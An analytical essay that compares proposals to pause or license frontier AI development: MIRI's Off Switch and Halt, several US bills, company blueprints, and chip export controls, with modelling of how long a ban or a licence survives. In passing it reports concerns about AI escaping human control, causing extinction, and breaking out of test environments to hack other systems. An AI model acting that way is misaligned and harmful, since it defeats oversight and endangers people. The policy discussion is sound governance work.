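Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, have described a pause in much more detail. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want governments to first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work on demand. Using it would begin a "Halt", a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier systems. The Halt would end when the field had "justified confidence" that work could resume without catastrophic risk, which Barnett and Scher think could take decades of research.

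Enforcement would rely heavily on controlling specialized chips. Training a frontier model currently takes many thousands of them, so governments could monitor where they are and how they are used. Barnett and Scher leave many details as research questions, such as which computers would need monitoring after a Halt began and what else governments could control besides chips.

They compare a Halt with three alternatives: a US government project to build advanced AI first, light regulation of private companies, and a standoff in which countries slow each other down by threatening sabotage. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as low under a Halt, medium under the standoff, and high under the other two. These ratings are their own judgements and depend on the belief that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably escape human control and cause extinction.

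Barnett and Scher also argue that an Off Switch would help governments deal with terrorism and geopolitical instability even if AI systems turned out to be easy to control. This is a good reason to build the switch but a much weaker one to use it, because they concede that a Halt would be difficult to implement and would delay AI's benefits.

In November 2025 MIRI researchers published a draft international agreement. The United States and China would lead a coalition that tracked AI chips, banned training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and outlawed research that advances towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. By outside estimates, OpenAI used about 20 times that much computation to train GPT-4, so the agreement would prohibit a training run of that size. People could still use existing models that were considered safe. The researchers acknowledge that better training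 methods could weaken the agreement by giving developers more capability from the same amount of computation, and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

### Borrowing from drug, aircraft and nuclear regulators

Markus Anderljung and colleagues made an early case for licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and that copies of a capable model can spread widely. They proposed that governments set safety standards, require developers to register and report their work, and enforce the standards, possibly through licences.

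Anderljung and colleagues considered licences for deploying a model and for developing one. A deployment licence lets a regulator examine the model before the public gets access. A development licence applies earlier, which matters if someone could steal the model or if the company's own use of it is dangerous.

A licensing system for frontier AI could copy any of several existing regulators. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission must license both the construction and the operation of a reactor. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design and must also approve major changes to it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies different defaults to testing a drug and selling it. Human trials can generally begin 30 days after a company applies unless the agency objects, but the company can't sell the drug until the agency approves it.

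In *Check Before Launch*, the think tank Third Way similarly argues that the United States vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public and should vet its most powerful AI models too. The comparison with cars is the weakest, because American manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. Third Way also points out that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests models, has a budget of $15 million, which is too little to assess them systematically.

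Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, doubts that its methods would transfer easily to AI. *An FDA for AI?* (2024), which he wrote with Carson Ezell, discusses approval regulation, in which a company must run required experiments to get a government licence. This works best when the product is well defined. A pill has a fixed composition, but a frontier model changes with updates and with the tools people connect to it. Drug trials also estimate how often fairly well understood harms occur, whereas nobody knows how to put a probability on some of the harms people fear from AI. Those harms could spread beyond a model's users, and several companies may share responsibility for how it behaves.

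Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval regulation, and think governments could overcome some of these problems by learning from other AI rules and improving the tests. That is a reason to start with narrower requirements, though supporters of rapid action could reply that learning enough might take longer than developing the next few generations of models.

Licensing could also face a constitutional challenge in the United States, where courts are very suspicious of laws that require official permission to speak. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that encryption source code was speech and that the government's export licensing rules for it were unconstitutional. The court later withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case. The government has a better argument for licensing AI models, because people do not read a model's weights, the numbers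 that determine what it does, to learn an author's ideas.

If courts treated the release of a model as speech, a licensing scheme that kept the model off the market for as long as officials took to review it would be hard to reconcile with *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Under that ruling on film censorship, a censor must promptly either approve a work or go to court to stop it.

### Approval without a licensing law

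The administration has delayed at least one release without a licensing statute. OpenAI announced in 2026 that, at the government's request, it was offering its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of trusted partners. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that this formalized government approval for the public release of frontier models.

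"Formalized" may be too strong a word, since OpenAI described a request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was working with the government to reach general availability quickly. Under a licensing law, a company would know which standard it had to meet and could challenge a refusal in court.

In August, several senators asked the administration which legal authorities it intended to use, whether it would use export controls to restrict access by foreign nationals inside the United States, and which agencies would make the decisions (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). The White House has since widened its role. Its SI Force set a December 31 deadline for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

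### The MONITOR Act

Three major frontier AI bills were before Congress or in draft in early December. Hashim and colleagues explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to the FDA's rule for selling drugs. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organizations would test it (Targeted News Service, December 3). The government could enforce the rule by refusing approval. Because only release requires approval, a company could apparently train a model and use it internally without approval.

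In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) argued in September that Congress had already failed once by letting social media companies regulate themselves. He welcomed the largest AI companies' calls for regulation and praised the idea of independent monitors inside them, but wanted a law that covered every company, not only willing ones.

An earlier bipartisan bill would also require approval before release. Under Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, developers could not deploy an advanced system in interstate commerce until it met safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The Department of Energy would test the systems, including by trying to find their vulnerabilities. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation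 Act* notes that the bill requires a recommendation to Congress within 360 days on permanent oversight, which could include licensing. The options for preventing or managing superintelligence even include nationalization.

### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and then a discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. The models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable if their models took unintended actions against other people or companies, which would give them a financial reason to be careful about risks that evaluators missed.

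Jacobs justified the bill by saying that AI developers now regulate themselves, even though their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". She also promised civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy, the only Republican sponsor, emphasized clear rules, an outside check on companies' work and room for Utah to set its own safeguards.

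The emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. During those months, a company could release a model without meeting the new standards unless the Commerce Secretary issued an emergency order.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act in July. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* says it took only seven weeks to turn part of a 269-page discussion draft into a bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) provides for federal oversight of development and deployment.

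The July bill relied mainly on disclosure and outside audits. All frontier developers would have to report serious safety incidents and publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks by the time they deployed it. Each violation could carry a penalty of up to $1 million a day, which state attorneys general who opted in could enforce alongside the federal attorney general, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

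The bill would also have a government-licensed independent verification organization assess whether the largest developers' safety frameworks were adequate for reducing catastrophic risk. A third-party auditor would separately certify that each company was following its published framework. The developers themselves would not need a licence to release a model.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* defends this approach on the grounds that AI changes too fast for a statute to set detailed technical standards. It argues that the specialists who assess companies would have more expertise and capacity than the government, and that the Commerce Department would intervene only when a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Companies would write the frameworks themselves, which is an obvious weakness. The regulator could set minimum requirements, but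 a lenient verification organization might still accept a poor framework, especially if these organizations compete for the companies' business.

The regulator's position also looked weak. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the July bill created the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in one line of its definitions section. That official would have to license the verification organizations, write rules on their conflicts of interest and decide what counts as a "substantial modification" of a model. The last task resembles an aviation regulator deciding when a changed aircraft needs new approval, except that developers may update a model many times a year.

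In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, original cosponsor Scott Peters said the bill would replace "a fifty-state patchwork" with uniform standards. Trahan gave up that uniformity in the revised version, which Obernolte has not formally joined. The revised bill still has no binding federal safety standards, so it would not meet the minimum demands that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies sent to Senate leaders in September. Their letter (ARI, 2026) asked for mandatory government standards, mandatory independent evaluations and a federal floor under state laws.

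A separate Senate draft in September would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal regulation would require a government review before release but give the evaluator no power to block a model. If the review missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that the requirement would be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It suggests that a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors, since there are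 only about five frontier labs. The blueprint would also make companies liable for severe harms, but it did not define a workable legal standard for that liability.

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, circulated a draft bill that Politico published in October. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might even make preventing the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now.

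Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future" as AI approaches superintelligence, Hashim and colleagues reported in December. Any standard that limited how capable models may become would need a measure that officials could check.

One candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. At one in five, its perplexity is 5, so lower perplexity means better prediction. In general, for N words to which the model gives probabilities p₁ to p_N, perplexity is exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N)/N). A limit would set a minimum perplexity for new models.

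A limit based on perplexity alone would miss much of what makes models capable. After learning to predict text, models usually go through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward them for completing tasks. This can make a model much better at writing software without making it better at predicting text. Such a limit could therefore push labs towards more reinforcement learning.

This is a problem with the measure rather than with limits themselves. Labs could add tests of software engineering or scientific research, but they would need to agree on which tests counted and keep developers from training for them. MIRI's cap on computation has the advantage that inspectors could apply it before a training run finished, whereas perplexity can be measured only once a model exists.

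Any agreement among competitors to hold back products also raises antitrust questions. In July, Sen. Schiff and members of both parties introduced a bill that would allow, but not require, AI companies to coordinate on delaying or limiting the deployment of high-risk models. The companies would have to give written notice first and coordinate solely to reduce security risks (Office of Sen. Schiff, 2026).

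### Slowing AI that improves itself

Several newer proposals concern AI systems that help build their successors. If each generation speeds up work on the next, a regulator that reviews only finished products may have less and less time to respond. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In response, George Whitesides and other members of Congress proposed the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would direct CAISI to track these capabilities, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

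The SAFE AI Act would let the government restrict AI development as well as monitor it. CAISI could cap how fast capabilities grow or the inputs used to develop a model, and could require companies to maintain "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The draft gives officials this power but sets no limit itself.

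California legislators have proposed going straight to a moratorium. On December 7 they introduced a package that would temporarily forbid self-improving AI, strengthen human oversight, create safety standards and ensure emergency shutdown plans exist, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). A lab could comply by moving the work to another state unless the law also covered models developed elsewhere. Drafters would also have to distinguish self-improvement from the ordinary use of AI to write code, which is already routine at the leading labs.

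### The default under each proposal

Until a legislature passes one of these bills or governments and labs reach an agreement, companies can keep developing frontier AI, subject to existing law and whatever the administration asks of them. The table shows what would happen if each proposal were adopted and the responsible officials then did nothing.

| Proposal | Type of rule | Default after adoption |
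|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Pause of at least six months | Training can resume after six months unless labs or governments extend the pause |
| October 2025 statement | Moratorium on superintelligence | Development stays forbidden until both conditions are met |
| Sanders's bill | Permanent ban on superintelligence | Development stays forbidden |
| Barnett and Scher's Off Switch | Means to stop AI work on demand | Development continues until governments begin a Halt |
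| Barnett and Scher's Halt | Global pause | Frontier work stays forbidden until there is justified confidence in its safety |
| MIRI's draft agreement | International pause based on computation | Training above the cap stays forbidden |
| Anderljung and colleagues' licences | Licence to deploy and possibly to develop | Licensed activities stay forbidden without permission |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Approval before deployment | Deployment stays forbidden until the model meets the criteria |
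| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Release stays forbidden |
| SAFE AI Act, release rules | Government standards and a power to block | A model that meets the standards can go out unless the Commerce Secretary blocks it |
| SAFE AI Act, growth limits | Power to limit capability growth | No limit applies until CAISI sets one |
| FRONTIER Act | Disclosure, audits and a power to block | Release goes ahead if the developer meets its duties |
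| September Senate draft | Duty of care and a power to block | Release goes ahead |
| OpenAI's June blueprint | Review with a deadline | Release goes ahead when the deadline passes |
| Schiff's July bill | Permission for companies to coordinate | Companies can release models unless they agree to wait |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Government monitoring | Development continues |
| California package | Temporary moratorium on self-improving AI | The work stays forbidden until the moratorium ends |

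## How a frontier AI pause or licence would hold under pressure

People who favour licensing frontier AI can argue that a ban breaks under a shock that a licence would survive by bending:

1. Sooner or later, some event will make the restricted technology look urgently necessary.
2. Under a ban, officials can't allow even the most urgent use without changing the law.
3. Under a licence, they can approve that use and keep the other conditions.
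4. A ban is therefore more likely than a licence to disappear in a crisis.

People who favour a pause can argue that clear lines hold while licences erode:

1. Most of the pressure on a rule comes in ordinary years, from companies that want slightly more than it allows.
2. A ban leaves them no small concession to ask for, because any permission would visibly breach it.
3. A licensing body makes many small decisions, which the companies follow much more closely than the public does.
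4. A licence will therefore permit more over time, even if nobody repeals it.

Both arguments could be right, since one is about crises and the other about ordinary years. The evidence supports parts of each.

The rise in killings in New Orleans and Russia's invasion of Ukraine make the first premise of the argument for licensing hard to dispute. The second premise is true but matters less than it seems to, because legislatures can add an exception to a ban, as Vermont and Germany did. Most city bans on facial recognition also survived the national rise in killings that helped end New Orleans's ban.

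The third premise fails when companies and foreign governments object to the licence itself. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced AI chips that also covered some model weights. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the Trump administration announced in May 2025, amid protests from industry and allied governments, that it would not enforce the rule. It formally rescinded most of it in November 2026. The system did not last even though officials could grant licences, but an agency can drop its own rule more easily than Congress can repeal a statute.

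Whether a condition is easy to check seems to matter more than whether the law around it is a ban or a licence. Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research has held for 36 years inside a licensing law, and states have rarely lengthened their lists of crimes that justify a face search. Both conditions are easy to check. San Francisco's approval process for surveillance tools, however, fits the argument that licences erode.

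A ban on superintelligence might not draw a clear line. The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). AI already exceeds people at some cognitive tasks and not at others, so officials would have to decide which tasks count. A ban on self-improving AI has a similar problem. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks whether it would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results. Lorica is wary of new AI regulation in general, but supporters of a pause would also need to answer this question.

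A cap on training computation is much easier to check, but better algorithms could weaken it, as MIRI's researchers acknowledge about their own draft agreement. An unchanged cap could then protect people less each year. However, Barnett and Scher point out that progress might get harder for rogue developers, for instance if new ideas become harder to find.

### A rival's advance, a recession or a missing cure

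A rise in crime threatened bans on facial recognition because the police could present the software as the remedy. For frontier AI, the closest counterpart is probably an advance by a rival country. According to Cappelletti, one of the central arguments against sweeping restrictions is already that China would continue while the United States slowed down.

Suppose a Chinese laboratory released a model that was clearly better than any American one at breaking into military computers. Unlike a city, which can wait for crime to fall, a government that fears falling permanently behind may think it has to lift its AI restrictions immediately. It might even lift them before a rival makes such an advance, just as Russia's neighbours left the landmine treaty before anyone had invaded them.

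Sanders proposes an agreement with China, like the arms treaty Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev. That would remove much of the pressure as long as each side believed the other was complying. A false suspicion of cheating could do as much damage as a real breach, so the pause would depend on good inspections.

Barnett and Scher think a short domestic pause could work because most frontier development is in the United States, but that a longer one would need global enforcement. They also ask how a global halt could survive short-term political changes at home, and say it would have to be stronger than the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, which President Trump withdrew from in 2018 without needing a vote in Congress.

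A licensing body could respond to a rival's advance by approving military models quickly or exempting them. The licence would probably stay in force, but it might let through the systems that most worried its supporters.

A recession would put pressure on both a pause and a licensing system. Sanders told the Associated Press that he thought Trump was "mainly concerned about the economic implications of a slowdown." Opponents could blame a pause for lost jobs and investment whether or not it caused them, as governors blamed old nuclear bans for high electricity bills. They could also blame a licensing body for delays. But if the recession began because investors lost faith in AI, companies would have less money for new models and a weaker case for hurrying.

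A medical benefit that a pause or licence seemed to withhold would create political pressure like that from an unsolved murder. A company might announce that a model it couldn't release had designed a treatment for a fatal childhood disease. Outsiders would struggle to check the claim without access to the model, and the children's parents would understandably want the company to try.

A licence could permit that one use under supervision. A pause could also make an exception, and Barnett and Scher would let people keep applying narrow AI systems to biology and medicine during a moratorium. But the most useful medical model might be a general one. Vermont's exception for child sexual exploitation covers a specific crime, whereas a company could describe almost any powerful model as a tool for medical research.

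### After a serious accident

A serious AI accident would instead create pressure for stricter rules. American drug regulation shows how much a disaster can strengthen a licence. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, recounts that in 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine containing a poison used in antifreeze, killing more than 100 people. Congress had favoured drug safety legislation for some time, but passed it only the next year. The 1938 law required companies to submit evidence of safety, but gave the Food and Drug Administration just 60 days to reject a drug.

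After thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress strengthened the law again in 1962. It gave the agency 180 days to review a new drug and required companies to show in clinical trials that their drugs worked. New drugs now needed the agency's approval, whereas before they could go on sale if it did not object in time. This licence became stricter over several decades, which counts against the idea that licences can only erode.

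So far, alarm without a comparable disaster has had less effect on AI law. In September 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The same day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive and Trump as still opposed to regulation.

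The administration instead reached a voluntary agreement with six companies that month. Besides hiring auditors by the December deadline, the companies agreed to form internal safety teams by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for technical controls by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The pledges could prepare companies for a law, but they could also give Congress a reason to delay one.

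Public support for restrictions may be broader than these results suggest. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and reports that midterm voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres. People who object to a data centre near their homes can support limits on building superintelligence without believing in it. If those campaigns keep organizing, a pause could have defenders with an immediate local interest in it.

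The rule in force would affect how people responded to an accident. If a regulator had approved the model that caused it, voters would ask why, and the regulator might start refusing applications, much as San Diego's council withdrew permission for plate readers. If the accident happened during a pause, the cause might be a secret project or a model from before the pause. Supporters would want stricter enforcement, while opponents would argue that the pause had stopped only the developers who obeyed it.

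### Renting computers abroad

An AI company could get around a national pause by renting computers in a country with no pause, much as San Francisco's police got around their city's ban by asking another department to run a search. The company wouldn't need to move its researchers or buy chips.

Chinese companies have already used a version of this method. American export controls have restricted shipments of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but a Chinese company could still use the same chips over the internet if they were in a data centre elsewhere. Four years later, the United States published a rule that aims to prevent companies from getting around the controls through data centres in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

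The rule took effect on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, suppliers need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines the speed of a chip's calculations with the number of bits in each. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, released in 2022, would reach it.

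Several details of the rule would help enforce a pause. It applies based on where a customer or its parent company is headquartered, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by renting through a foreign subsidiary. It adds together the capacity of linked data centres, which makes it harder to stay below the threshold by dividing the work. It also covers chips whose use changes after they are sold. Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

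However, a supplier needs a licence only if it knows about the prohibited use, and customers have a reason to hide it. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of concerns about diversion. In early December, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the alleged diversion of chips to China through the company Megaspeed. According to Hashim and colleagues, Huang said he had not known about it.

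Developers might evade either a pause or a licence requirement by moving abroad. A pause would give every developer who wants to continue a reason to leave. Under a licence requirement, a company with a reasonable chance of approval might prefer to apply, but one that couldn't get a licence would have the same reason to leave as under a pause. American control over chips would help enforce either rule, but only while developers couldn't get equally good chips elsewhere.

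### Industry influence over the regulator

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. The risk is greater for a licensing body that deals with the same few companies every month and needs their engineers to explain how their models work. It would probably also hire staff from those companies and later lose staff to them.

*Certified Safe* treats the small number of developers as an advantage because a regulator would have few models to examine. It also argues that requiring approval would reduce the companies' information advantage over the government. Both points are reasonable, but a few large companies can also agree on what they want from a regulator more easily than hundreds of small ones.

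The government's voluntary review of frontier models shows how its influence can grow before a licensing law exists. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that a June 2026 order created a review window of up to 30 days but didn't give the government authority to approve or block a launch. Officials finalized a testing framework in August but had not released it by mid-September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

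Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies that had read the secret review framework were the large ones, and that open-source developers were largely left out. Large companies could therefore prepare for the tests and suggest changes that smaller rivals had no chance to oppose. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether officials have loosened a condition.

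A pause gives a regulator fewer applications to approve, but somebody still has to decide when it ends. The Sanders–Casar bill would stop development of the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then focus on influencing those rules. They might want different rules, and even their own staff disagree. Current employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, signed statements supporting the bill.

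### Coverage over ten and twenty years

A ban that blocks more activity than a licence but is easier to repeal could protect people either more or less overall, depending partly on how long they need the protection.

Suppose a ban blocks 95% of a risky activity and has a 10% chance of repeal each year, while a licence blocks 60% and has a 2% chance of repeal each year. Assume that repeal can happen only at the end of a year and that nothing is blocked afterwards. These numbers are invented to illustrate the calculation.

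In the first year, the ban blocks 95%. There is a 90% chance that it is still in force in the second year, so its expected coverage is 95% × 0.9, or 85.5%. In the third year it is 95% × 0.9², or about 77%. Adding up the years and dividing by their number gives:

Average coverage = c × [1 − (1 − r)ᵀ] ÷ (r × T)

Here c is the share blocked while the rule is in force, r is the yearly chance of repeal and T is the number of years. Over ten years, the formula gives 0.95 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ÷ (0.1 × 10), or about 62%, for the ban and 0.60 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰) ÷ (0.02 × 10), or about 55%, for the licence.

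| Period | Average coverage, ban | Average coverage, licence | Chance the ban survives | Chance the licence survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 78% | 58% | 59% | 90% |
| 10 years | 62% | 55% | 35% | 82% |
| 20 years | 42% | 50% | 12% | 67% |
| 30 years | 30% | 45% | 4% | 55% |

The ban does better at first because it blocks much more and has had little time to fail. From the seventh year, its expected annual coverage is lower than the licence's, but its early lead keeps its average since the start higher until the licence overtakes it during the fourteenth year.

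On these numbers, a ban would therefore work much better for a pause meant to give researchers five years to solve a specific problem than for one that might have to last for generations. Barnett and Scher want a halt to last as long as necessary, "be that years, decades, or centuries". For a halt to have a 90% chance of lasting even 50 years, its chance of repeal would have to be about 0.2% a year.

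The result is sensitive to the assumptions. The ban would also do better over 20 years if its yearly chance of repeal were below about 7.5%. The yearly repeal rate has been 0.75% so far for local bans on facial recognition, and it was 4.2% for state nuclear bans even while states were repealing them. A 10% rate is pessimistic by comparison, though neither figure is a forecast for frontier AI, which will face different pressure.

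The assumption that the licence keeps blocking 60% favours licensing. If its coverage also shrank by 3% of its value each year, the 20-year average would fall from 50% to about 39%, slightly below the ban's 42%. A decline too slow to notice in any one year could therefore reverse the result.

What replaces a repealed ban matters even more. New Orleans and Virginia replaced theirs with conditional rules. If the hypothetical licence always replaced the hypothetical ban, starting with the ban would give average coverage of about 71% over 20 years, compared with 50% from starting with the licence. Starting with the ban would then be better over any period longer than a year. But nothing replaced California's body-camera ban when it expired, so supporters of a pause couldn't count on getting a licence afterwards. They could improve their chances by writing the replacement into the original law.

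A constant chance of repeal is also unrealistic. States left their nuclear bans alone for decades and then repealed six in about ten years. A frontier AI ban might face little risk of repeal in most years but a very high risk in the year a rival pulled ahead. If developers were also closest to a dangerous system that year, average coverage would overstate the ban's protection.

### Where the comparison with police software fails

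A pause on frontier AI should be easier to enforce than the facial recognition bans in San Francisco and Austin, at least until cheaper methods let more developers catch up. Thousands of American police departments could use facial recognition, but only a handful of companies can build frontier models, so inspectors would have far fewer places to watch than a city auditor trying to find every face search. Training the most capable models cost more than $100 million in 2024, and *Certified Safe* projected that the cost would reach $1 billion by 2027.

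The large investments also make a pause harder to keep. A facial recognition vendor loses one customer when a city bans the technology, but under a pause a frontier developer could lose the product its investors' money depends on. It would have a strong reason to spend heavily on repeal, and its investors, chip suppliers and builders would have reasons to help.

Armed forces have a greater interest in frontier AI than they had in a city's facial recognition searches. Barnett and Scher expect governments to become more involved as AI systems grow in military and economic importance. A legislature might exempt military work to get a pause or licensing law passed. Nuclear regulation already has such an exemption, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not license the US Navy's reactors. But if the danger is that a sufficiently capable system would escape human control, a military system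 could be just as dangerous as a commercial one.

A pause also has an advantage over the bans in New Orleans and Virginia. Those bans took a working tool away from detectives, but a ban on superintelligence would forbid something nobody has, so companies arguing against it could describe only what they expected to build.

The most important difference is that harm from frontier AI may be irreversible. If a city lifts its ban on facial recognition and restores it a year later, the police can stop searching. But restoring a pause on frontier AI after a year would not make researchers forget what they had learned, and the government might be unable to recover the weights of a model that someone had published or stolen.

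Average coverage can be misleading when any one project could cause a permanent catastrophe. Suppose developers attempt 20 such projects in a year. A ban that blocks 95% lets one through, and a licence that blocks 60% lets through eight. If each project that goes ahead has an independent 1% chance of causing the catastrophe, the total risk is about 18% with no rule, 8% under the licence and 1% under the ban. The risk falls roughly in line with coverage.

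If each project has a 50% chance of causing the catastrophe, the catastrophe is almost certain with no rule, more than 99% likely under the licence, and 50% likely under the ban. Blocking 60% of the projects therefore barely reduces the risk, but a ban also does almost nothing after it is repealed. People who think the danger is this great need a rule that blocks nearly everything and almost never lapses, and neither rule in the example comes close. Those who think each project carries a small risk can reasonably accept incomplete coverage if the rule lasts.

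This disagreement about risk explains much of the disagreement about durability. For Barnett and Scher, a rule that is loosened in a crisis may already have failed, because a model it then allows could cause the catastrophe. Someone more worried about ordinary accidents or misuse can treat a bad approval as a mistake the regulator might correct next time.

### Mixed designs

A pause can include conditions for lifting it. *We're not ready*, an essay on pausing and company safety policies, describes a pause that would end once it was clear how to make some further progress with negligible catastrophic risk, and resume before developers went beyond that point. According to the essay, it is plausible that pauses, or small increases in scale separated by pauses, should continue for decades or more.

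A recurring pause is more flexible than a permanent ban, but how it returns is crucial. If a legislature had to vote for each pause, companies would need to block only one vote, and each increase in scale would give them a more valuable product to defend. The law could instead permit training only up to a stated amount of computation. A developer who reached the limit would have to stop until officials approved the next increase.

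Supporters of stricter AI rules disagree about how much to decide in advance. *RSPs are pauses done right*, an essay by an Anthropic researcher who helped draft the company's responsible scaling policy, argues that pause advocacy "seems to lack any sort of coherent policy position". Under a responsible scaling policy, a developer tests its models and is supposed to stop development if the results show a danger its safeguards can't yet handle. Such a rule could win support from people who reject a general pause but would agree to stop developing a model that failed its tests.

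A commenter on *RSPs are pauses done right* agreed that concrete criteria for ending a pause would be good to have, but thought it dangerous to demand them before researchers were ready. The commenter worried about pressure in the field to produce measurable results quickly. A bad test could do more harm than leaving the criteria undecided, because companies would train their models to pass it and then have a strong case for resuming.

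A law could leave the final test open and keep the pause in force until an independent body had published a test and a model had passed it. This would avoid setting a standard too early, but companies could fairly object that the law didn't tell them how to comply. Scaling policies avoid that objection, but a company that adopts one voluntarily can rewrite the condition that would require it to stop.

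A licence refused by default can work almost like a pause. *Certified Safe* describes a scheme in which a company would need authorization before training a model above a large computation threshold, and getting it would require an estimate of how the model's capabilities would progress. During training, the regulator would set requirements for release, and the company would plan experiments to show that the model met them. The company could release the model only if the results satisfied the regulator, and would have to maintain certain safety and security measures afterwards.

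According to the proposal, nobody yet has a complete list of requirements or reliable experiments for each one, so an honest regulator might have to refuse every application for years. It would face the same pressure as a government enforcing a ban, with the added problem that it could relieve the pressure by accepting weaker evidence. A statutory limit, like Britain's 14-day limit, would prevent the regulator from giving way on the most dangerous work. A company could also break the rules by using an unapproved model internally, so inspectors would need access before release.

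If a pause needed renewal every two years and each vote had an 80% chance of passing, the pause would have only about a one-in-three chance of surviving five votes. Some people support even a short pause because they expect it to make later pauses easier. It might, particularly if officials used the time to build inspection systems. But if the pause lapsed and no disaster followed, opponents would cite that as evidence that it was unnecessary.

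The permission could expire instead, so that a developer's authorization to train larger models ended after two years unless the legislature or regulator renewed it. This would work less well for models already in use, because hospitals and businesses might depend on them by the renewal date, and regulators could not recall weights that thousands of people had downloaded. Officials would therefore have to decide on renewal before a company trained its next model, when they would know least about what that model could do.
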